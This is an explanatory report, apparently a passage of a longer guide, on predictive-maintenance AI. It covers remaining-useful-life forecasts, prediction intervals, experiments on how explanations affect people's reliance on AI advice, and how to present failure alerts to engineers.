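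If inspections cost a tenth as much, the limit rises from 15 to 65 per cent of the cost of a failure. The formula leaves out inspections of machines that really are failing, and including them lowers the limit to 61 per cent. A system whose alerts are mostly false can therefore be worth having if inspections are cheap.

In this framework, an explanation can reduce the cost of maintenance, for instance by directing the crew to the right component. If it halves the cost, the limit for servicing every flagged machine doubles to 31 per cent, but still only 15 per cent of the alerts are right.

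Hughes and colleagues also simulated 300 remaining lives and compared an accurate opaque model with a less accurate explainable one. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, the explanations had to cut the maintenance bill by 37 per cent for the explainable model to match the opaque one. When maintenance cost less than 22 per cent as much as a failure, no saving was large enough. The study assumes these savings rather than measuring them. It also applies them to false alerts, which is optimistic because the explanation of a false alert may send the crew to a part with no fault.

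### Late and early forecasts

An RUL forecast can be wrong in two directions, and the costs differ. If it is too long, the machine may fail before the crew gets to it. If it is too short, the crew may discard a part that still had some life in it. The 2008 competition that used C-MAPSS data scored late and early forecasts differently. With $d$ as the forecast RUL minus the true RUL, the penalty for each engine was

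$s = e^{d/10} - 1$ for $d \ge 0$, and $s = e^{-d/13} - 1$ for $d < 0$

The penalty is $e^{2} - 1 = 6.4$ for a forecast 20 cycles too late and $e^{20/13} - 1 = 3.7$ for one 20 cycles too early. It grows exponentially with the error, so a forecast 50 cycles too late has a penalty of 147, about the same as 23 forecasts each 20 cycles too late.

Competitors adapted their forecasts to the scoring rule. Ramasso and Saxena report in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* that the winning team limited its longest forecasts to reduce the risk of a penalty for late forecasts. The organisers had changed the distribution of RULs in the final test set partly to catch this tactic. The ranking also depended on the measure, since the runner-up on the final set had a smaller average error than the winner (15.4 cycles compared with 16.2).

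The constants 10 and 13 come from the competition, not from any operator's accounts. Hughes and colleagues suggest choosing a time window that matches how the plant works, such as 14 days if staff review forecasts weekly and schedule work for the following week. A forecast of 16 days for a machine that fails on day 13 then counts as a missed failure. A forecast of 60 days for a machine that fails on day 30 carries no penalty, although its error is ten times as large.

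### Prediction intervals from several networks

A forecast of 40 cycles is more useful with a prediction interval, such as 27 to 53 cycles, and the percentage of such intervals expected to contain the true remaining useful life (RUL). *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) recommends removing a compressor when the lower end of the interval reaches the safety limit. This protects against late forecasts but causes some compressors to be removed early.

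One way to get an interval is to train an ensemble, several networks that start from different random weights. Each of the $M$ networks outputs a forecast $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the noise it expects. With $\mu$ as the average forecast, the total variance is

$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu^2$

Suppose five networks forecast 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 cycles, each with a standard deviation of 6. The combined standard deviation is 6.6, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 27 to 53. If they forecast 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 with the same individual standard deviations, the average is still 40 but the interval runs from 10 to 70. A heatmap explaining the middle network's forecast of 40 could be the same in both cases.

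A Bayesian network, like the one in the Delft counterfactual study, gives a similar spread of predictions. Monte Carlo dropout produces one by randomly switching off units in each run. In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, one ordinary network took 1.4 hours to train, so an ensemble of five would take about 7 hours. The Bayesian versions took between 7 and 21 hours.

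Relying on one model can hide disagreement between models. Yardimci and Cavus (2025), in *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models*, compared survival forecasts from several models on C-MAPSS and found that using only one may increase risk in some scenarios. Even models that agree can be wrong, because networks trained on the same engines can all make the same mistake. The ensemble formula does not guarantee that a 95 per cent interval contains the true remaining useful life 95 per cent of the time.

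### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does give such a guarantee, by measuring how wrong the network has been on machines it did not train on. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, describe the usual version, which works with any RUL model:

1. Developers set aside some machines with known failure dates and train the network on the rest.
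2. They forecast the RUL of the machines they set aside and record the size of each error.
3. They sort the $n$ errors and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept. Call this error $q$.
4. For a new forecast $\hat{y}$, the interval runs from $\hat{y} - q$ to $\hat{y} + q$.

With one error from each of 99 machines and a 90 per cent target, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 22 cycles, a forecast of 40 gets an interval from 18 to 62. If the new machine comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the machines does not affect the probabilities.

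The method needs enough failed machines. With ten errors and a 95 per cent target, step 3 requires the 11th smallest error, but there are only ten. Using many windows from each machine produces more errors, but errors from the same machine are not independent. In *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, Le and Nguyen (2026) count each engine's whole history as a single observation in their theory of how much data RUL models need.

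The basic interval also has the same width for every machine, even though forecasts on C-MAPSS become more accurate as engines approach failure. One remedy is to divide each error by the error that a second model predicts for that window, then multiply $q$ by the predicted error for the new machine. Another is to train models for a low and a high estimate of the RUL and use the set-aside machines to adjust the gap between them. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier found that this method produced the narrowest intervals on average.

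### Why the guarantee is an average

A prediction interval's stated coverage is an average over machines and may not hold for the one that sent the alert. Suppose the intervals contain the true remaining useful life 97 per cent of the time for 900 healthy engines, but only 77 per cent of the time for 100 worn ones. Average coverage is 95 per cent, yet the intervals fail most often on the engines that need attention.

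In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, 95 per cent intervals from a statistical model, rather than from conformal prediction, contained the true RUL in 93.2, 97.1 and 94.8 per cent of windows in three scenarios. These figures are averages over all stages of a compressor's life, so they cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the intervals are accurate at each stage.

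Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, did measure coverage by stage. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including FD001 and FD003 from C-MAPSS, and divided the engines' records into five bands of remaining life. They also compared two ways of setting data aside, by whole engine and by individual row. The table shows how often 95 per cent intervals contained the true RUL on new engines with no change in fault type:

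| Conformal method | All records, set aside by engine | All records, set aside by row | Worst band, by engine | Worst band, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Low and high estimates | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |

Setting aside rows breaks the guarantee because the model has trained on other rows from the same engine. Its errors on the set-aside rows are smaller than on a new engine, so the intervals are too narrow.

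The intervals that achieved their target coverage were very wide. The constant-width version spanned 66 per cent of the range of remaining life, or about 82 cycles when the cap is 125. A forecast of 40 cycles would come with an interval from zero to 81, which barely helps schedule a repair. Lawal and colleagues trained their model on at most 3,000 rows of smoothed sensor values and did not use a recurrent network. A more accurate model would produce narrower intervals.

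Calibrating separately for each group of machines can even out the coverage. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) tried this on steel samples, and the intervals became about 9 per cent wider on average. For RUL, the machines would have to be grouped by forecast, since nobody knows the true RUL when the alert arrives. The coverage would still be an average over each group. Lawal and colleagues note that no method with limited data can guarantee the stated coverage for every individual input.

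### Machines unlike the training data

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when a machine differs from those that developers set aside to calibrate it. Such differences are common even in simulated data. In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, three of the nine test engines in two N-CMAPSS subsets wore in ways that went beyond anything in the training data. The simulator's hidden health values showed this, but an operator has only the sensor readings.

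Software can check whether those readings look familiar, for example by training a classifier to distinguish new windows from training windows. One conformal method uses such a classifier to give more weight to similar past cases, and gives no finite interval when there are too few. When Lawal and colleagues tested models beyond their training range on five datasets, this method gave no finite interval 98 per cent of the time. The 11 methods that always gave one had average coverage of only 46 per cent on those datasets. Giving no finite interval is safer, but someone then has to decide what to do with the machine.

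A check on inputs cannot detect every change. Lawal and colleagues trained models on FD001 and tested them on FD003, which adds fan wear. The sensor readings overlap widely, so the cautious method still made a prediction 63 per cent of the time. Its intervals contained the true RUL in 97 per cent of those cases, and the constant-width intervals contained it in 94 per cent. This coverage is reassuring for this pair of subsets, but the wide intervals and the cap on RUL probably helped.

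An air-quality sensor in the same study did worse. One method's coverage dropped to between 69 and 74 per cent from December to March because the relation between the readings and the pollution had changed. At most 1.6 per cent of the winter readings on any single input fell outside the range of the earlier data, so a range check would have shown little sign of the problem. This kind of change can be detected only by comparison with true values, which are scarce in maintenance.

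Ensembles are still useful under such changes for comparing how reliable forecasts are likely to be. In the study's hardest tests, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 60 per cent of the time, but wider intervals tended to go with larger errors. An engineer could check the forecasts with the widest intervals first, without assuming that the intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time.

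### When an odd explanation should lower confidence

An explanation can be evidence of whether an alert is right if the company has compared past explanations with what crews found. Suppose the compressor temperature ranked first in 8 of the 9 true alerts and 30 of the 49.5 false ones, and an outdoor sensor ranked first in the rest. An alert then has a 21 per cent chance of being right if the compressor temperature ranks first, and a 5 per cent chance if the outdoor sensor does. These probabilities come from the inspection records, without which an engineer can only go by whether an explanation looks odd.

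Even without such records, a faithful explanation can give engineers good reason to doubt a forecast if it shows that the forecast depends on a sensor known to be broken, or on last week's work order. The engineer can replace the suspect readings with values from a working instrument and run the network again. If the alert disappears, it depended on the bad readings.

An odd explanation alone is weaker evidence against a forecast. The outdoor sensor may be a suppressor variable that the network uses correctly, or the explanation method may have misdescribed the network. The oddness may also come from a fault that was absent from the training data, in which case the forecast is less trustworthy but the machine is in greater need of inspection. A normal-looking explanation does not prove that a forecast is sound either. In the bearing example, the drifted room sensor caused a false alert while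 its own score stayed at zero.

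## What experiments show about people's decisions

An engineer can make the wrong decision even with a faithful explanation and a realistic prediction interval, so researchers have to test on people whether explanations improve decisions. In the most useful experiments, one group gets an AI system's advice, another gets the same advice with an explanation, and the researchers compare how often each group is right. Few of these experiments use maintenance data, and those that do are small. Larger ones have tested factory workers, radiologists and people recruited online.

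### Reliance, trust and satisfaction

To rely on a forecast is to act as if it were correct. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the forecasts that are right and rejects the ones that are wrong, so there are two ways to fail:

| | Person follows the forecast | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast is right | appropriate | underreliance |
| Forecast is wrong | overreliance | appropriate |

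Strictly, overreliance means following a wrong forecast that the person could have rejected. An engineer who follows a wrong forecast because they had no way of knowing that a sensor had drifted makes a mistake but does not overrely. Experiments seldom make this distinction. For example, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) measures overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people followed.

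The two kinds of error have to be counted separately because an explanation can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and people follow a share $u$ of its right answers and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones. If there are only two options, the share of correct decisions is

$p\,u + (1-p)\,r$

An explanation may make people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose it raises $u$ by 10 percentage points and lowers $r$ by 10. If the AI is right five times out of six, the share of correct decisions rises by about 7 points. If only 15 per cent of its alerts are right, as in the fleet of 1,000 machines, that share falls by about 7 points.

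Trust is an attitude toward the system and satisfaction is how much people like using it, so neither is a good substitute for measuring what people do. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how connected they felt to the AI, including how much they trusted it. People who gave higher ratings made more correct decisions (a correlation of 0.26), but they also followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions (0.22). How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. The trust people reported in the water-pump study therefore does not show whether they relied on the system at the right times.

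### Wind-turbine inspectors with and without AI

Studies that compare people who use an AI with explanations to people who use no AI cannot show what the explanations contributed, because the AI's answers alone may account for the whole improvement.

*AI-assistance for predictive maintenance of renewable energy systems* (2021) has this limitation, although it is one of the few studies to test working maintenance inspectors. Its 54 technical inspectors looked for bearing faults in endoscope images, with and without AI assistance. The 2,301 images came from 138 wind turbines. With assistance, inspectors worked faster and had better specificity, the share of sound bearings they correctly passed:

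| Inspectors | Improvement in specificity | Improvement in time efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| Specialists | 4.7% | 6.4% |

Generalists gained about five times as much specificity as specialists, yet both groups rated the system as useful and were willing to use it again. A company that relied only on its specialists' opinions would overestimate how much the system had improved their work. The experiment supports giving AI advice to inspectors, especially generalists, but provides no evidence for adding a heatmap or a sensor ranking to that advice.

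### Hydraulic maintenance: three small experiments

The experiments closest to failure alerts use sensor readings from a hydraulic system. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, slightly faulty or failing. A decision aid gave its own estimate every time. The display showed a diagram of the system, graphs of sensor readings and a table of probabilities. Each student worked through four blocks of 12 cases, with a different explanation in each block:

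- no explanation
- a bar graph of how much weight the aid had given to each of five sensor readings
- if-then rules that led to the estimate
- both the weights and the rules

The estimate was wrong in two of the 12 cases in each block, either because the aid had used a reading outside the company's stated best practice or because it had given too much weight to an unreliable one. These should have been favourable conditions for an explanation, because the weights could directly reveal the error. The team calculated the weights from engineering rules instead of applying an attribution method to a network, so faithfulness was not the problem either.

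The table compares each explanation with none. An odds ratio above 1 means that people did the right thing more often:

| Explanation | Correct judgement of the component | Followed a right estimate | Rejected a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Rules | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Both | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.43 |

(The 1.19 follows from the reported coefficient of 0.17, which the paper also prints as the odds ratio, apparently by mistake.)

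None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was any difference in trust, workload, confidence or response time. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that disclosing an aid's reasoning does not necessarily affect performance. Their caution is justified, because the experiment was too small to show that explanations *don't* help. With 24 students and two wrong estimates per block, each explanation had only 48 chances to help someone catch an error. The standard error for the weights gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 3.4 for the odds ratio in the last column, so the weights could have made people much better at rejecting wrong estimates, or somewhat worse.

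The students had also learned to calculate the correct answer by hand from the graphs and the table, so the explanation had less to add. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues raise a different possibility, that people might have benefited more if the team had not restricted the model to a few readings.

Later experiments by Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson had more encouraging results. Gentile summarises two of them in *Publications*, each involving hydraulic maintenance and 24 people. The 2023 experiment tested normative explanations, which generally compare a case with what is typical, and contrastive ones, which explain why the answer is one option rather than another. Normative explanations reduced decision time and perceived workload. Adding contrastive explanations made people better at distinguishing the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones.

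This is the improvement that matters most for failure alerts, because greater willingness to follow the aid could not have produced it. But the summary gives no effect sizes, and the experiment was as small as the one by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues. In the 2025 follow-up, adding counterfactual explanations reduced false alarms and may have reduced decision time and workload. Gentile advises caution about these benefits, and the title of that summary calls the improvement in reliance minor.

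### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards within 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect.

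The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience. Their 9,600 assessments are a large number, but judgements by the same person are not independent, so the comparison of the two groups rests on 48 people. The team then ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two shares, the faulty items caught and the sound items passed:

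| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
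| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmap raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, and workers with and without it took about five seconds per board. Those who saw it followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. The second result is less certain, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards. The increase in wrong predictions overruled, from 86.4 to 96.9 per cent, is therefore about half a board per worker.

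Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. With the heatmap, the average worker did 0.7 points better than the AI alone. Much of the heatmap's benefit therefore came from workers overriding fewer of the AI's correct predictions.

The radiologists' results are more mixed. They found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap, and their gain came from clearing more healthy patients. The figures in the table imply that the share of healthy X-rays they passed rose from about 68 to 77 per cent. With the heatmap, they followed more of the AI's correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit to experts following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The part about overruling fits the factory workers but not the radiologists, who mostly became more willing to agree with the AI.

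The net effect in the experiment was more correct decisions, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. By the formula for correct decisions, a gain of 9.7 points on right predictions and a loss of 6.9 on wrong ones gives a net gain whenever the AI is right more than 42 per cent of the time. If engineers responded in the same way to a fleet's alerts, of which 15 per cent were right, they would make about 4 points fewer correct decisions. They might well become more sceptical after a few false alerts, so the calculation illustrates the risk and does not predict what would happen. The drop in overruling wrong predictions is also uncertain, because each radiologist saw only five of them.

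### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In the Siemens experiment, the heatmap usually helped people look in the right place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) examines what happens when a heatmap doesn't, using two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether a mould contained faulty bars. They always knew whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty, and for half of the experiment they also saw highlights on the areas behind that classification.

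The highlights made people faster. They reduced errors when the AI had detected the fault and highlighted the right spot, but increased them when they marked an intact area and the real fault was somewhere else. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould, so they looked at the fault less often. The effect varied considerably from person to person.

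A failure alert can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engine has a worn fan and the network correctly forecasts a failure, but the heatmap highlights the compressor temperature. A crew that inspects the compressor and finds nothing wrong may conclude that the alert was false. Without the heatmap, they might have checked the fan too. This can happen even when the explanation is faithful, because a network can rely on a sensor some distance from the worn part.

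The experiments also show that faster work is an ambiguous result, because an explanation can save time either by directing people to the fault or by leading them to stop looking before they have found it.

### The average effect across 33 studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. XAI is the usual abbreviation for explainable AI. Because the studies used different tasks, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

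$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$

The numerator is the difference in average accuracy between the two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation among individuals. Haag applied a small correction for studies with few participants. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.09 would move them to about the 54th.

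| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

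The first comparison covers about 4,600 participants and the second about 7,700. Most of the benefit of explained AI evidently comes from the AI's answer. The explanation adds little, and its effect was not statistically significant in the studies at low risk of bias. Common problems in the other studies were unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment, and no published analysis plan. Leaving out only the studies at high risk of bias reduced the average effect from 0.09 to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

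The effects of the three kinds of explanation in the table did not differ significantly. Only attributions had a significant effect of their own, but the interval for counterfactuals includes an effect nearly twice as large as the one for attributions. Haag concludes that the type of explanation alone does not account for the variation in results.

Senoner and colleagues' results are much larger than this average. If their two groups were of equal size, the effect was about 1.0 standard deviations for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Expertise probably does not explain the factory result, because people recruited online also improved by 6.3 points on the same boards. The task seems more important, since a worker can compare the highlighted spot with the faultless board and see at once whether a component is missing. Haag similarly argues that an explanation helps when its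 form suits the decision, although the meta-analysis did not test this.

Haag cites an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to the available information, and their decisions sometimes got worse. The same could happen with a failure alert if a sensor ranking drew an engineer's attention away from a reading that showed the fault but that the network had not used.

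The small average effect also explains why small experiments disagree. Researchers would need nearly 2,000 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. They would need only 16 or 17 per group for an effect as large as the one at Siemens. The hydraulic experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues gained some precision by testing everyone with every explanation, but not nearly enough to detect an average effect of the size Haag found.

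Haag excluded designs in which the same people take part in more than one condition, because they may carry over what they learn from one condition to the next. This would also rule out the chocolate-factory experiments. The meta-analysis also excludes tasks in which people estimate a number, so it contains no direct evidence on whether explanations help people judge an RUL forecast.

### Explaining why one answer is better than another

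An engineer who suspects the fan but receives an alert about the compressor may want to know why the alert is about the compressor instead. A list of compressor readings does not fully explain this. Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations designed for this situation. Their system predicts what a person is likely to choose and explains how the AI's choice differs.

They asked people online to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals and levels of fitness, and analysed the answers of 628 of the 800 they had recruited. People working without help were right about 30 per cent of the time. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 main questions, and when it was wrong, it suggested a plausible alternative. Before and after these questions, everyone answered five without AI, which showed how much they had learned:

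| Condition | Correct with AI help | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | – | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The contrastive explanations did not make people more accurate while they had the AI, and they did not significantly reduce overreliance. On the questions the AI got wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy to 14 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for people without AI help.

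Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the design of the contrast may have contributed. When the AI was wrong, the alternative it discussed was an even worse choice, so people compared two bad options and picked the better one. Asking people to decide first did not reduce overreliance either, although it had in earlier studies. The explanation criticised each person's own choice, which may have made the AI's wrong answer more persuasive.

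When people later worked without the AI, those who had seen its choice contrasted with the predicted human choice scored 47 per cent, significantly more than the 39 per cent for those who had seen only reasons for the AI's choice. The gain was larger among people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking. Learning matters in maintenance because engineers need their own skill when an alert is wrong or when the machine has a fault that was not in the network's training data. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which staff lost accounting skills after years of using an automated system, and the loss became apparent only when the company discontinued the system.

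The experiment measured learning within a single session, so the learning may not last. It also had no group that received the AI's suggestions without an explanation, so it can compare different kinds of explanation but cannot show whether explanations increased overreliance.

### From pictures to sensor forecasts

Much of this evidence comes from experiments on image heatmaps, which are numerous enough to justify a systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024). The hydraulic experiments, by contrast, tested 24 people each. The finding most likely to carry over from images to sensor data is that people search less once something has directed their attention. This tendency doesn't depend on images, and a ranked list of sensors directs attention much as a highlight on a picture of a chocolate mould does.

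The large benefit at Siemens is less likely to carry over to failure forecasts. Highlighting part of a circuit board can show which component is missing, but an engineer who sees a highlighted temperature in a window of sensor data may agree that it is high and still not know whether the bearing is worn, the room is hot or the sensor has drifted. Finding out requires a trip to the machine. The benefit might be closer to that at Siemens where the engineer can check the explanation quickly, for example against a second thermometer, but none of these experiments tested this.

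False alerts were also rarer in these experiments than they can be in maintenance. In the Siemens experiment, 14 per cent of the boards were defective, which Senoner and colleagues say is more than workers would normally see. The AI's published accuracy implies that 26 of the 29 boards it flagged were defective. For the X-rays, it was five out of eight. In a fleet where only 15 per cent of alerts are right, an engineer has much more need to reject the AI's advice, and the evidence that explanations help people do that is weak. The factory workers improved, the radiologists apparently got worse, and contrastive explanations made no significant difference in the exercise experiment. The 2023 hydraulic experiment is the most relevant positive result, but it needs repeating with more people.

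The decisions also differ in how much time they allow. Workers at Siemens had about ten seconds to approve or reject a board, while an engineer with a forecast of 40 cycles may have days to choose between an inspection, a repair and waiting for the next planned stop. The engineer could use the extra time to examine the explanation properly, or to find convincing reasons to believe a misleading one. The question differs as well, since even in the hydraulic experiments participants judged a component's present condition, not its remaining life.

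A direct test would give working engineers real forecasts of remaining useful life, with and without explanations, and include false alerts as often as they occur on the job. It would record which component the engineers inspected, whether they acted in time and how many sound parts they replaced. Researchers could use past cases in which the machine's failure is already on record, so they would not have to wait for new failures.

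## How to present an explanation with an alert

None of these experiments tested a complete failure alert on working maintenance engineers, so most advice about presentation has weaker support. A recommendation counts as tested if an experiment measured its effect, as reasoned if it follows from how forecasts and explanations work, and as customary if practitioners use or like it but nobody has shown that it improves decisions.

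### Who needs what, and when

*Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) describes how alerts about wind-turbine brake pads pass through an operator's staff. A monitoring team reviews the model's output and writes a summary. An operations and maintenance team, which may know little about machine learning, decides what to do. If the risk is serious, it informs the site team, which inspects the turbine and may call in a contractor.

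Wang's example summary attributes the predicted failure of a turbine's brake pad to a rise in the brake caliper's temperature. The monitoring team may know that this describes how the model made its prediction, but to engineers on site it looks like a diagnosis, so the summary has to make the difference clear when it is first written.

Most plants have similar roles, even if one person fills several of them:

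| Role | Decision | What the person needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineer | whether the alert is credible and which faults could explain it | attributions, raw sensor trends, similar cases, limits of the network | when the alert arrives |
| Planner | when to stop the machine and what to order | prediction interval, chance that the alert is right | after the engineer's review, and again if the forecast moves enough to affect the schedule |
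| Technician | what to check at the machine | sensor locations, normal readings, a check that could refute the alert | before leaving for the machine |

The support for this division is reasoned. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, also recommends fitting explanations to roles. The project (May 2022 to April 2025) had 15 partners and eight use cases in settings such as pulp mills, mines and power plants. Operators at one power plant wanted to open the explanation dashboard on demand rather than keep it always visible, and they wanted the AI to send alerts but leave the final judgement to them. These preferences are good reasons to keep the alert short and put the details one click away, but the support they give is customary, because the guidebook doesn't report whether the operators made better decisions.

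### One pump alert in two versions

Suppose a network monitors a cooling-water pump, and its alert is a single line:

*Failure in 12 days, caused by vibration sensor 3.*

A better alert, based on the same forecast, could look like this:

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | If the pump is failing, expect failure in 5 to 21 days (central estimate 12). | reasoned |
| Past alerts | Crews inspected the pump after each of the last 40 alerts of this kind and found a fault 14 times. | reasoned |
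| Sensors the network relied on | Vibration sensor 3, drive-end bearing: 6.8 mm/s (normal at this load: 2.0 to 3.5). Motor speed: 2,960 rpm (normal: 2,940 to 2,980). Both with 30-day trends. | customary |
| Similar past cases | Pump 7, March: worn bearing. Pump 2, June: loose mounting bolt. Pump 7, October: no fault found. | customary |
| Check that could refute the alert | Measure vibration beside sensor 3 with a handheld meter at the same load. If it is below 3.5 mm/s, suspect the sensor. | reasoned |
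| What the network cannot see | Oil condition, seal leaks and any work since Monday. Its training data contain no seal failures. | reasoned |

The interval matters most to the planner. If a replacement bearing takes ten days to arrive, a forecast of failure in 12 days suggests the planner can wait for the inspection before ordering, but an interval that starts at 5 days suggests ordering now. The interval should come from a method whose coverage developers have checked on other pumps. Participants who tried the EXPLAIN project's mining dashboard varied in how well they understood its uncertainty band, so stating the interval in words is probably safer than shading it on a graph.

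The alert needs the record of past alerts as well as the interval. Developers usually calibrate intervals on machines that ran to failure, so the 5 to 21 days apply only if this pump really is failing, and in 26 of the 40 earlier cases the crew found no fault. The alert gives the counts instead of "35 per cent" because 40 alerts are a small sample, and the true rate of alerts with a fault could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to one in two.

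The phrase "caused by vibration sensor 3" must be removed because the sensor only measures the vibration. "Caused by vibration" would also be wrong, since vibration may be a symptom, like the temperature in the bearing example. "The network relied on" is accurate if the attribution method has passed faithfulness tests. Motor speed is listed although its reading is normal; the network may use it to estimate how much vibration to expect. The normal range shown beside the reading should discourage a crew from inspecting the motor first.

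Raw trends let the engineer check whether a reading rose gradually, jumped overnight or has been odd for years. In the mining evaluation, operators found an overview of sensor readings more useful than a list of models. At the power plant, most users liked seeing how a signal should have looked, because their existing systems had no such comparison. They rated feature importance as the most helpful part, because it would guide a field operator to the problem. It can only partly do this, since the fault may not be at the sensors it ranks highest, so the remaining sensors should stay easy to reach. The chocolate-factory experiments support this precaution, but only for pictures.

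Users in the EXPLAIN Project also liked seeing similar cases, especially with links to logbook entries that suggested solutions. Some users were confused when the mining dashboard drew old trends on top of current ones, so separate graphs are better. The list of similar cases should include false alerts, such as the October case. If it showed only pumps that failed, every new alert would look right. Showing similar cases is still a matter of custom, because studies of similar examples have not found a clear effect on accuracy.

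A check that could refute the alert, such as measuring the vibration at sensor 3 with a handheld meter, gives the technician something specific to do. "Inspect the pump" is too vague, because almost any result would be compatible with the alert. If the meter shows 3.0 mm/s, the engineer can replace sensor 3's reading with that value and rerun the network. If it shows 6.8 mm/s, the vibration is real, but a loose bolt could still be the cause.

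The last line shows the crew which types of failure they cannot rule out just because the network gave no warning. A technician who knows that the training data contain no seal failures has a reason to inspect the seal during the same visit.

### Why the forecast changed

A second alert for the same pump should show what has changed since the first. Suppose the network predicted on Monday that the pump would fail in 19 days, and on Friday that it would fail in 12. The countdown is seven days shorter, but four of those days have passed, so the predicted failure date is only three days earlier. The alert should show the date as well as the countdown, and should note whether anyone serviced the pump or retrained the network in between. Attribution scores divide all seven days among the readings, so the engineer should not read them as an explanation of the three-day shift alone.

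Wang built software that compares two forecasts for the same turbine. It lists the inputs whose SHAP scores changed most and shows their values on both dates. In one example, the predicted probability of brake failure fell by 5.5 percentage points between 10 and 30 January 2020. The three largest changes in score were:

- +0.30 for a measure of brake hydraulic pressure
- −0.27 for lost power generation during stoppages
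- +0.25 for a measure of vibration

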